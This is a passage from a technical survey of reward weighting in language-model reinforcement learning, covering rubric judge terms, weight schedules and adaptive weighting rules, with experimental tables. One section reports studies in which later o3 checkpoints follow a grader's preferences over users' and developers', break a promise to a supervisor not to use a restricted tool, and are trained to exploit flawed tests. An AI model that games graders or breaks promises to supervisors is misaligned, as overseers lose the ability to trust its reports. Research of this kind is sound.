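| 0.5 | 17.0% | 20.8% | 49.3% | 42.4% | 32.4% |
| 0.3, all answers | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 27.1% |

The judge term raised average accuracy at every weight when only correct answers could earn it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weight of 0.5 distracts the model from finding the answer. A more specific possible explanation comes from Vollmer's condition for length rewards. Suppose half the correct answers satisfy the whole rubric and half satisfy none of it. At a weight of 0.3, the correct answers that satisfy none of the rubric fall below the group's average reward once 82% of the rollouts are correct. At 0.5 this happens at 67%, so training discourages correct answers more often.

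The rubric also reduced shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp questions that every version answered correctly. Before reinforcement learning, the model's responses satisfied 4.5 of about 10 statements on average. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 4.0, and training with the rubric raised it to 5.2. The agent trained on correctness alone had learned to answer from the last few clues without checking the others. This worked within the 64,000-token limit used in training, but with 128,000 tokens its BrowseComp accuracy was 18.9%, down from 20.5% before reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the rubric reached 24.8%.

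The benefit disappeared once wrong answers could earn the rubric reward. Early in training, many groups contain few or no correct rollouts, and in those groups a failed rollout with well-documented reasoning gets a positive advantage. If all the rollouts fail, the weight of 0.3 cancels when the advantages are normalized, as the weight of any auxiliary term does when the rollouts differ only in that term.

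*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Its method centres the process scores according to whether the answer was right, so that wrong answers don't gain a net bonus. Without the centring, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.92% to 67.78%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a code-generation method that instead rewards the reasoning only if the program runs successfully.

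In an experiment by Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, the judge term had no such condition and displaced the main objective. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of film-trailer editing, from choosing shots to adding sound and transitions. Each finished edit received an outcome score from 0 to 1. A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn, meaning every action the agent took along the way. The advantage of turn t in rollout i was

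$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\mathrm{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where r is the judge's score, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn in the other rollouts as well as this one. On 81 tasks from unseen films, the average outcome score was 0.284 before training and 0.413 after training on the outcome alone. With λ fixed at 0.5 it was only 0.334. The judge's scores continued to rise during that run while the outcome score declined after update 30. By the end, 44.1% of rollouts ran out of budget before finishing, compared with 0.3% without the judge, and the agent made 166 tool calls per task instead of 52.

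A likely cause of the extra work is that the judge gave higher scores for inspecting footage and reflecting on it. These are good habits in any single turn, but they use up the budget when the agent never stops. Zhao and colleagues give a similar interpretation. The extra work did not come from summing step scores, because each turn's advantage contained only that turn's score.

The judge term still raised the score on the longest task, adding sound and transitions, from 0.201 to 0.239. The untrained model's attempts at this task mixed good and bad turns more evenly than its attempts at the other tasks, and a single outcome score reinforces or discourages all the turns in an attempt together. Phasing out the judge term partway through training gave the best overall average, 0.447, which suggests that the term helped early on.

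A small process term can also protect a skill that the outcome reward would damage. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of logic tasks, varied the weight of a term that compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution without using a judge. Training on outcomes alone left the model worse than before at abductive problems, which require finding the best explanation of given facts. A process weight of 0.2 reversed this decline.

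### Rubrics without a correct answer

When a task has no checkable answer, the rubric may have to serve as the main reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice by training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on a weighted sum of criteria, with a judge that scored final answers instead of reasoning steps. It then measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

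| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score but displaced what the score was meant to measure. Because the points are summed, an answer can make up for a missed emergency with several easy points. Before training, the team edited the model's answers and rescored them. Naming an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

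Changing how the criteria combine helped more than changing their weights or shortening the answers, neither of which helped much. An all-or-nothing group gives a reward only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For scores of 0 and 1, this is the same as the minimum rule, and it stops easy criteria from compensating for a hard one in the same group. However, the rewards from different groups are still added together, and appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's. The same kind of training lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue but raised it in writing.

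Developers can avoid setting a separate weight for each criterion by asking the judge to compare whole responses, as Agarwal and colleagues did for agents that use tools. The team found that separate scores often did not distinguish a run that refused a planted instruction immediately from one that followed it for several steps before refusing. A direct comparison can capture this difference.

### Sensitivity to what a grader prefers

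A model may also learn about graders in general and act on its beliefs about what they reward. In July 2026, OpenAI published a study of this with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

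Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint from a training run on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows, and its size shows how strongly. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and developers. The difference changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the shift was specific to graders.

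The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

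All the checkpoints came from one run, so the comparison can't show whether a judge term strengthens this tendency more than a correctness reward does. Training that rewards cheating does seem to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed tests. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in that version, compared with 33 in the original. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had weaker cheating habits and changed far less.

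Letting a grader see a model's reasoning during training could make that reasoning less useful for oversight. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge, easily measured loss of this kind but doesn't rule out a serious one.

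## Weights that follow a schedule

When Zhao and colleagues phased out their judge term partway through training, their film-editing agent scored higher than one trained on outcomes alone. Both agents were training on the same reward function by the end, so the gap came from something earlier in the run, unless it was due to chance. Developers who schedule reward weights rely on early training having such lasting effects.

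In a schedule, each weight is a function of the training step, w_k(t). *Warm-up* holds a weight at or near zero and raises it later. *Annealing* lowers a weight, often to zero. A *hand-over* lowers one weight while raising another. A related method keeps the weights constant and changes a target, such as a token limit, inside one of the reward terms.

### Why only the final weights should matter

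With a drift penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β). This formula does not include the training step, so if a run reached the optimum after its last change of weights, the final policy would not depend on the earlier weights. A lasting effect of a schedule is a form of *path dependence*, in which two runs end with the same reward function but produce different models because they followed different schedules.

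There is an exception when developers replace the reference policy during the run. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes training in rounds, with the current model as the new reference in each round. If every round reached its own optimum, the exponentials would multiply, and after N rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_N(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(x,y)\right),$$

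where τ plays the role of β and R_i is the reward in round i. Early weights now count as much as late ones, but only through their total. An auxiliary weight of 1 for ten rounds and 0 for the next ten gives the same policy as a weight of 0.5 for all twenty, and so does the reverse order. A comparison of schedules therefore has to match the average weights as well as the final ones.

### A strategy that has become rare

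Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum, and they update the model using only the rollouts they sample. Suppose a model can approach a problem with a careful strategy, which earns a main reward of 1, or a shortcut, which earns 0. Early in training, a brevity bonus favours the shortcut, and the probability of the careful strategy falls to 0.001. The developers then remove the bonus.

The reward now favours the careful strategy, but a group of 16 rollouts has a 98.4% chance (0.999¹⁶) of containing no example of it. Every rollout in such a group scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the 512 rollouts per step used in *DeepSeek-R1*, a careful one would appear about once every two steps, so the strategy can come back, but slowly.

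GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up. The formulas in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) give a learning signal 32 times as strong with the division as without it at a pass rate of 0.001, but that figure assumes large groups. In a group of 16, a lone careful rollout has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it, so the gain is about fourfold.

The table shows how long the careful strategy takes to return to a probability of 0.5 in a simple model where each update shifts the strategy's log-odds in proportion to the learning signal. The times in each column are relative to the time from a starting probability of 0.1.

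| Starting probability | Groups of 16 without the strategy | Time, with division | Time, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 47 | 76 |

The drift penalty also helps if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference model used the careful strategy 30% of the time. To push that down to 0.1% at the optimum, the early reward must favour the shortcut by a net 6.06β. This is 1.5 points if β is 0.25, but only 0.006 points if β is 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. Once the bonus is gone, the penalty adds the same 6.06β to the careful strategy's lead of 1 point. At the smaller β this makes almost no difference, and if the developers have since reset the reference, the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the careful strategy.

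Lowering a weight to a small value can have a very different result from removing it. Suppose the careful strategy succeeds 40% of the time and the shortcut always collects a leftover bonus of 0.01. The careful strategy earns forty times as much on average. But when a single careful rollout appears among 15 shortcuts, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 if it succeeds and −3.87 if it fails, because normalization cancels the size of the bonus. With a 60% failure rate, its average advantage is −0.77, so training makes it rarer. If the bonus were exactly zero, a failed attempt would tie with the shortcuts and get an advantage of zero, and the average would be +1.55. A model that began with mostly careful rollouts would keep that strategy even with the bonus, since a lone shortcut would usually score far below its group's average. In this example, the strategy the model ends up with depends on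 where it started, and more training would not change that.

With other mixtures, training ends in the same behaviour wherever it starts. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed an equally weighted main and auxiliary reward, with the auxiliary one easier to obtain. They proved that GRPO's average update leads to the auxiliary-favouring behaviour from any starting policy. In one calculated run, the strategy that pursues the main reward starts at 45% and the auxiliary-favouring one at 5%. The main-reward strategy gains share at first and then loses nearly all of it, so anyone who stopped the run early would have concluded that the good start was enough. When Li and colleagues trained real models, a lower auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

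Earlier rewards may also change how fast a model learns later. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trained copies of two small Qwen3 models on button games. Some copies received rewards that depended on their answers, while matched copies received the same number of rewards regardless of their answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers later learned faster than copies with no reward training, and the matched copies learned about as fast as the untrained ones. The tasks were synthetic and the training changed only part of each model's weights, so the size of this effect in ordinary post-training is unknown.

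### Moving a target while the weights stay fixed

The clearest evidence for path dependence comes from the length curriculum of Hammoud and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a target length that fell from 256 tokens to 87, while the weights on correctness, length and format stayed constant. The control had a target of 87 throughout. Both runs therefore ended on the same reward. These are the accuracies after training on GSM8K:

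| Test | Fixed target of 87 | Target falling from 256 to 87 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.71% | 86.20% |
| SVAMP (reworded problems) | 77.67% | 85.00% |
| GSM+ (adversarial variants) | 62.75% | 67.58% |

On GSM8K, the average answer had 87.0 tokens with the fixed target and 88.8 with the falling one, so the curriculum's extra accuracy did not come from longer answers. After training with the fixed target, the model scored slightly below its pre-training-run score of 83.55%. In a second pair of runs, on the harder MATH500 problems, the curriculum scored 43.40% with shorter answers, and the control scored 38.80%. Both runs used the same 500 problems for training and testing, so this result is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

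The control matches the curriculum's final target but not its average, which was about 162 tokens. A comparison of three curricula comes closer to matching both. Each ran for 600 steps and went from 256 to 87 tokens, in one, three or seven drops. The tokens and accuracy are averages over five benchmarks:

| Drops | Steps at the final target | Average target | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
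| 1 | 300 | 172 | 248 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 150 | 162 | 135 | 57.9% |
| 7 | 75 | 159 | 115 | 57.9% |

The run with one drop spent the most time at the final target and ended furthest from it. Hammoud and colleagues call this schedule slow and attribute the result to its late tightening, but by their formula its target reached 87 tokens at step 300, earlier than in either of the other schedules.

The shape of the length reward suggests a better explanation. The reward falls to zero at twice the target, or 174 tokens for a target of 87. After a single drop to that target, a model that has learned to write about 256 tokens earns no length reward, and shortening its answers to 200 tokens would not change that. With three drops, each new target is 70% of the last one, so an answer at the old length still earns 57% of the maximum, and a slightly shorter one earns more. The single-drop model's GSM8K answers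 averaged 178 tokens at the end, close to the length at which the reward begins.

Distance from the target cannot be the full explanation, because the control also started with answers of about 258 tokens and did reach 87. Perhaps the untrained model's lengths varied enough for some rollouts to fall below 174 tokens, and 300 steps at a target of 256 removed most of that variation, making short answers a rare strategy like the one in the worked example. The share of rollouts below 174 tokens when the target dropped would show whether this happened. This explanation would not account for the same run scoring only 9.8% on MATH500, when the other two scored about 38%, and Hammoud and colleagues report no repeated runs that might rule out chance.

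The path between the two targets also mattered in another test. Lowering the target by an equal amount at each step gave an average accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 57.9% when each step lowered it by an equal proportion. Most of the gain was on the two hardest benchmarks. The equal-amount schedule also kept the average target about ten tokens higher. Because the prompt states the token budget, all of these schedules changed the model's instructions as well as its reward.

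Changing a reward's target during training can also fail to help. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, rewarded longer reasoning in models that call software tools. One version of the length reward had a fixed target of 512 tokens, and another had a target that rose to 1,024 during training. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, the rising target scored lower than the fixed one for all three models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 46.20% without a length reward, 33.23% with the fixed target and 28.51% with the rising one. The two versions ended with different targets, so the schedule itself may not have caused the further drop, but it clearly did not stop the length reward from hurting performance.

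### From format to correctness

*ToolRL* also tests a hand-over, in which the model is meant to learn the output format first, because it is easier, and then concentrate on making correct calls. The standard reward gave 0 or 1 for format and −3 to 3 for correctness. Qian and colleagues compared it with a second fixed reward, in which both terms had a maximum of 1, and with two schedules. One schedule changed the weights abruptly at step 30 of a little over 100, and the other changed them gradually throughout training.

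The ratios below compare the width of the correctness range with that of the format range. GRPO's advantages depend on this ratio, not on the overall scale.

| Reward | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 6 : 1 | 6 : 1 | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Equal maxima, fixed | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
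| Abrupt schedule | 2 : 1 | 12 : 1 | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Gradual schedule | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual changes help and abrupt ones do harm. But the abrupt schedule ended at a ratio of 12 : 1 and the gradual one at 3 : 1, and neither ratio matched a fixed-weight control. The abrupt run may have done badly because 12 : 1 is a poor ratio. Fixed runs at both ratios would have settled this. The gradual schedule also kept changing until the last step, which left no time for its effect to fade.

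The abrupt run's results still weakly suggest path dependence. In all three models, it spent more than two thirds of its training at 12 : 1, yet scored within 1.2 points of the run that stayed at 2 : 1. The 1.5B model also had the same weakness in both runs. When none of the available tools suited a request, it recognised this 10.61% of the time after the abrupt schedule and 16.44% after training at 2 : 1, compared with 56.44% after standard training. It seems that the first 30 steps taught the model to call a tool whatever the request, and the later weights did not undo this. A fixed run at 12 : 1 with the same weakness would refute this explanation.

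Even without a schedule, influence shifts to some extent from the format reward to the other rewards, because a constant format weight matters less as the model masters the format. Once every rollout earns the format reward, annealing its weight changes nothing, as a proof in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) confirms.

### Delaying a length penalty

*Kimi k1.5* delays its length penalty because early experiments suggested that the penalty could slow the first phase of training. The model trains without the penalty at first and then with a constant one for the rest of the run, which is a single step, although the paper calls it a gradual warm-up. The paper shows no run with the penalty on from the start.

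Yuan and colleagues ran something close to that control on logic puzzles. Their length reward did harm when they used it from the start of training, but not when they added it after ordinary training. Both procedures end with the same reward. The delayed version had more training in total, which could account for part of its advantage. Still, the harm from early use fits the worked example of a strategy that has become rare.

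A length penalty can still reduce accuracy when it is introduced late in training. For a short-answer version of k1.5, the developers added a separate final phase with the penalty and a much lower cap on length. That model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-reasoning version scored 77.5%.

For later models, the same team limited output length during only part of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often could not make use of a larger budget afterwards and kept cutting their reasoning short. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between m steps with a budget and m steps without one. Even in the budget phases, it enforces the limit only on problems that the model solves often enough. Applied to Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. The report gives no results for a budget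 that stayed on throughout, so the benefit of alternating is unmeasured.

### Auxiliary rewards that disappear

Kimi K2.5 can split a task among several copies of a model that work at the same time. The developers trained only the *orchestrator*, which creates these sub-agents and assigns their work, and kept the sub-agents frozen. Its reward was

$$R = r_{\mathrm{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\mathrm{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\mathrm{finish}},$$

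where r_perf scores the result, r_parallel rewards the creation of sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that they complete.

The auxiliary term r_parallel guards against *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything through a single agent. This is the rare-strategy problem again, since a model that almost never delegates produces almost no delegated attempts whose main reward can be compared with the others. K2.5's algorithm also subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which slows the recovery of a low-probability strategy. The orchestrator can also earn the parallel bonus through *spurious parallelism*, creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. Another auxiliary term, the reward for finished subtasks, discourages this, although an orchestrator could presumably satisfy both terms with many trivial subtasks.

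The developers lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the run so that the final policy would optimize only the main objective. This schedule uses path dependence deliberately. The temporary bonus makes delegation common enough for its effect on the main reward to show, and training on the main reward should then preserve delegation where it helps.

*Kimi K2.5* shows parallelism and training accuracy rising together, but reports no run with constant auxiliary weights and no run without the auxiliary terms. Its headline comparison is between a single agent, which scored 72.8% on a search task, and the parallel system, which scored 79.0%, so it does not test the effect of the schedule. Delegation could also have survived because the developers limited the number of steps along the longest chain of work and chose tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within that limit. *Reinforcement Learning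 for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which uses this reward as its main worked example, finds too little published detail on the ablations, data and optimiser for others to reproduce it.

A different auxiliary term has had a fuller comparison. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, trained agents for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Their auxiliary term credits the student model for tokens that an already trained teacher considers more likely than the student does. They ran it with a fixed weight, with a preset annealing schedule, and not at all. The figures are average success rates after 150 updates:

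| Teacher and student | Teacher | No guidance | Fixed weight | Annealed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teaching 7B | 40.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
| 1.5B teaching 14B | 40.9% | 61.9% | 40.9% | 47.7% |
| 3B teaching 7B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 61.2% |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within two points of its teacher. This is an effect of the mixture, because the guidance term was still pulling the student towards the teacher at the end of training. Annealing the weight beat keeping it fixed in all three cases, but it beat training without guidance only with the better teacher. If the annealed weight was close to zero by the end, the harm from the weaker teacher persisted after its guidance had faded.

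A third version removed the teacher completely once the student had caught up, so it finished training on the same objective as the unguided runs. It scored 64.8%, 66.3% and 64.7%, 4 to 12 points above those runs. This is good evidence that a temporary term can help within a limited budget, although Huang and colleagues trained each model only once and evaluated it three times.

### A controlled test

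None of these experiments fully separates the effect of changing the weights from the effect of the weights themselves. A suitable test of annealing would need several runs of equal length. In the example below, the auxiliary weight falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of training:

| Run | First half | Second half | Average weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
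| Reversed | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flat, then removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the annealed run differs from the one that never used the term, the early reward had a lasting effect. If the annealed run also differs from the reversed and flat runs, the order or shape of the schedule matters, because those three have the same average and final weights. The constant run shows the effect of holding the same average weight fixed. A developer who compares only the annealed and constant runs, as is common, cannot tell whether the benefit came from the gradual change or from having no auxiliary term at the end.

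The learning rate should stay constant in all the runs, since a falling rate gives early weights more influence than late ones. Even when a reward term's weight has the same average in two runs, its influence may differ, so recording how much each term varies among rollouts throughout training helps.

Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, five runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. The gradual schedule in *ToolRL* scored 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than the standard reward in two models and 0.5 points lower in the third, with each result based on a single run.

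The second half of training, when the reward weights stay at their final values, has to be long enough to distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent difference. Sampling many responses at intervals and counting how often the affected strategy appears measures this better than comparing final benchmark scores. If the strategy becomes equally frequent in runs where the reward was annealed and runs that never used it, the schedule only changed the speed of learning. If the frequencies level off at different values, the effect has lasted, as it did in one deployed product where a habit continued after the reward that caused it was gone.

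## Weights that adapt during training

A schedule depends on a prediction of the order in which a model will learn, and that prediction can be wrong. The schedule in *ToolRL* moves weight from format to correctness because format is supposed to be easier to learn. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same tool-calling task with equal weights and saw the opposite order. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format score started rising rapidly only after that.

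An adaptive rule sets the reward weights from measurements taken during training rather than from a prediction. At each step, the policy generates rollouts, and the rule computes a statistic for each reward term, such as its mean, spread or gradient. A formula turns these statistics into weights, and the weighted reward is used to update the policy, whose new rollouts provide the next statistics. The weights and the model's behaviour therefore affect each other. This feedback is self-correcting if improvement on a term lowers its weight, but if improvement raises the weight, the feedback amplifies whatever the model has started to do.

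### Progress on the trade-off frontier

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two methods for adapting reward weights during training. The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on MATH500 problems with three pass-or-fail rewards. The accuracy reward required an exact match with the reference answer. The conciseness reward depended on how a response's length compared with the average length of earlier rollouts, so the standard tightened as responses got shorter. The clarity reward required explicit step words such as "first" and "second".

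The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole weighted sum by a factor that depends on recent progress. It stores the validation scores of the checkpoints on the *Pareto front*, those that no other checkpoint matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The *hypervolume* is the volume of all score combinations that some stored checkpoint equals or exceeds. If a new checkpoint adds ΔHV to this volume, the next step's rewards become

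$$\tilde R = m\sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad m = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}).$$

Suppose there are two objectives, and the only stored checkpoint scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.90 for clarity. A new checkpoint that scores 0.85 on both adds a strip of area 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425, which raises the factor m from 0.50 to 0.56. The factor never falls below 0.5, because the team found that zero rewards led to longer and worse responses.

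The multiplier m applies to every term, so it cannot change the balance between them. Under GRPO it should have almost no effect, because the advantage doesn't depend on the overall scale of the rewards. The GRPO runs with and without the multiplier still differed, by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points of accuracy and by −82, −4 and +81 tokens under the three sets of weights tested. If the multiplier did cancel out, these differences are due to other variation between runs.

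The multiplier can matter in REINFORCE and RLOO because they don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it acts like a change in step size. With REINFORCE, all three objectives improved in two of the three settings. With RLOO, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points, but responses grew by about 135 tokens in two of the three settings.

### Influence on the gradient

The second method does change the balance. Let J_k be the expected reward on term k, and ∇J_k its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that term fastest. The method computes

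$$u_k = \Big\langle \nabla J_k,\ \sum_j \nabla J_j \Big\rangle, \qquad w_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_t u_k/\mu)}{\sum_j w_j^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_t u_j/\mu)},$$

where η_t is the learning rate and μ controls how strongly the rule resists changing the weights. The inner product u_k contains the squared length of the term's own gradient plus its agreement with the other gradients. A term gains weight relative to the others if the model can still improve on it quickly, or if improving on it also helps elsewhere.

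Lu and colleagues prove that one weight cannot outgrow another without limit. If no gradient is longer than C, there are K objectives, and the values of η_t/μ add up to at most ℓ over the run, then

$$\frac{w_i^{(T)}}{w_j^{(T)}} \le \frac{w_i^{(0)}}{w_j^{(0)}}\exp(2KC^2\ell).$$

The guarantee holds only if the learning rate decays fast enough for the sum to stay finite. It is also loose, since with three objectives and C = ℓ = 1 it allows the ratio to reach e⁶, about 400. The derivation assumes that the total gradient is a weighted sum of the separate gradients. GRPO violates this assumption when it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the weights.

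In the tests, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. This fits separate runs in which a model trained only for conciseness reached its best score at about step 165, while one trained only for clarity did so only after step 240. The table compares the method with the fixed weights that emphasized conciseness and clarity most, at 0.375 each. Each cell gives the average accuracy, token count and clarity over the checkpoints on the frontier. The last column comes from the experiment on the first method, which used a constant learning rate.

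| Algorithm | Fixed weights, decaying rate | Gradient-based, decaying rate | Fixed weights, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 | 83.6% / 650 / 0.980 | 83.7% / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5% / 1,361 / 0.825 | 80.2% / 1,202 / 0.868 | 77.8% / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 83.0% / 824 / 0.940 | 82.0% / 701 / 0.980 | 83.0% / 565 / 0.967 |

Adaptive weights did better than the matched runs in the first column, particularly under GRPO, where responses were 192 tokens shorter at the same accuracy. But the fixed-weight GRPO run with a constant learning rate did as well as the adaptive one, apart from a 0.01 difference in clarity. The decaying learning rate seems to have hurt the fixed-weight runs, and part of the adaptive rule's gain came from offsetting that.

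The method also gave limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy. Apart from training speed, the published results cover only the rewarded objectives, measured on unseen problems. Lu and colleagues don't report whether responses with more step words are easier to follow.

### Spread relative to the mean

Computing a gradient for every term is expensive. He and colleagues measured 344 seconds per training step for the gradient-based method on a 3-billion-parameter model with two rewards, compared with 119 for plain GRPO. Their own method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, took 122. It needs only each term's mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k over the batch, which it combines into the *coefficient of variation*:

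$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}.$$

The reasoning is that once a model has mastered a term, the remaining differences between rollouts are mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples, one of four rollouts makes the first progress on a hard term, scoring 0.04 while the others score 0. On an easy term, all four score close to 1, give or take 0.03. Under GRPO with equal weights, a chance dip on the easy term cancels that rollout's lead, so its advantage is zero. The coefficient of variation is about 0.02 for the easy term and 1.7 for the hard one, so under the new weights the rollout's advantage reflects its progress.

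The rule applies these weights to the raw rewards with GRPO, and after separate normalisation with GDPO. For a term that a share p of rollouts passes, the coefficient of variation is √((1−p)/p). If groups have about the same spread as the batch, this is also the term's relative influence under GDPO. Under GRPO, the relative influence is this value multiplied by the raw spread, which gives 1 − p, the share of rollouts that still fail. A term with a 1% pass rate therefore has about ten times the influence of a term with a 50% pass rate under GDPO, but only about twice the influence under GRPO.

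He and colleagues tested both versions on tool calling and on summaries of Reddit posts, which a judge model scored for quality and conciseness:

| Training | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Summaries (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, stage-aware | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
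| GDPO, gradient-based | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, stage-aware | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

The stage-aware runs scored highest in every comparison, but the gains on tool calling were between 0.08 and 1.04 points. The benchmark has 3,331 cases, so sampling error alone is around 0.8 points. The team repeated the evaluations but reported no repeated training runs. The low overhead is better supported than the higher scores. The same judge used the same rubric to produce both the training reward and the final score for the summaries, so the experiment doesn't test whether readers would prefer them.

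### Rules that favour opposite terms

Other rules use the same statistics but set different weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, set each weight to 1/σ_k so that a term with a wide spread cannot dominate one with a narrow spread. They measured the spreads on about 5% of the training data, called the results initial weights and doubled the one for covering the sources' topics. They describe no later recalculation, so the weights may have stayed fixed during training. If a developer recalculated them at every step, a term the model had nearly mastered would gain more and more weight as its spread approached zero.

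Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, do the reverse. They normalise each term separately and then weight it in proportion to its standard deviation, on the view that a large spread means a strong signal. Multiplying a normalised score by σ_k undoes the normalisation, however, so

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_{k,i}}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}.$$

Within a group, this is the ordinary GRPO advantage with a larger denominator. The larger denominator shrinks the update, most in groups where the terms conflict, but keeps the balance between terms the same as in a plain weighted sum.

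Wang and colleagues adjust each term's weight by its distance from the term's maximum instead of by the term's spread. The weight w_k becomes w_k(1 − s_k)^γ, where s_k is the term's batch average as a share of its range. In their runs, increasing γ from 0.25 to 1 raised correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 but lowered the length score from 0.986 to 0.899, so γ can be used to trade one against the other.

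The table compares the rules for a hypothetical model that writes code. It assumes that every group has the following statistics and that the developer starts from equal weights. Correctness is the share of tests a program passes, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The length term is pass-or-fail, and 80% of responses pass, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40.

| Rule | Weights, correctness : length | Influence, correctness : length |
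|---|---|---|
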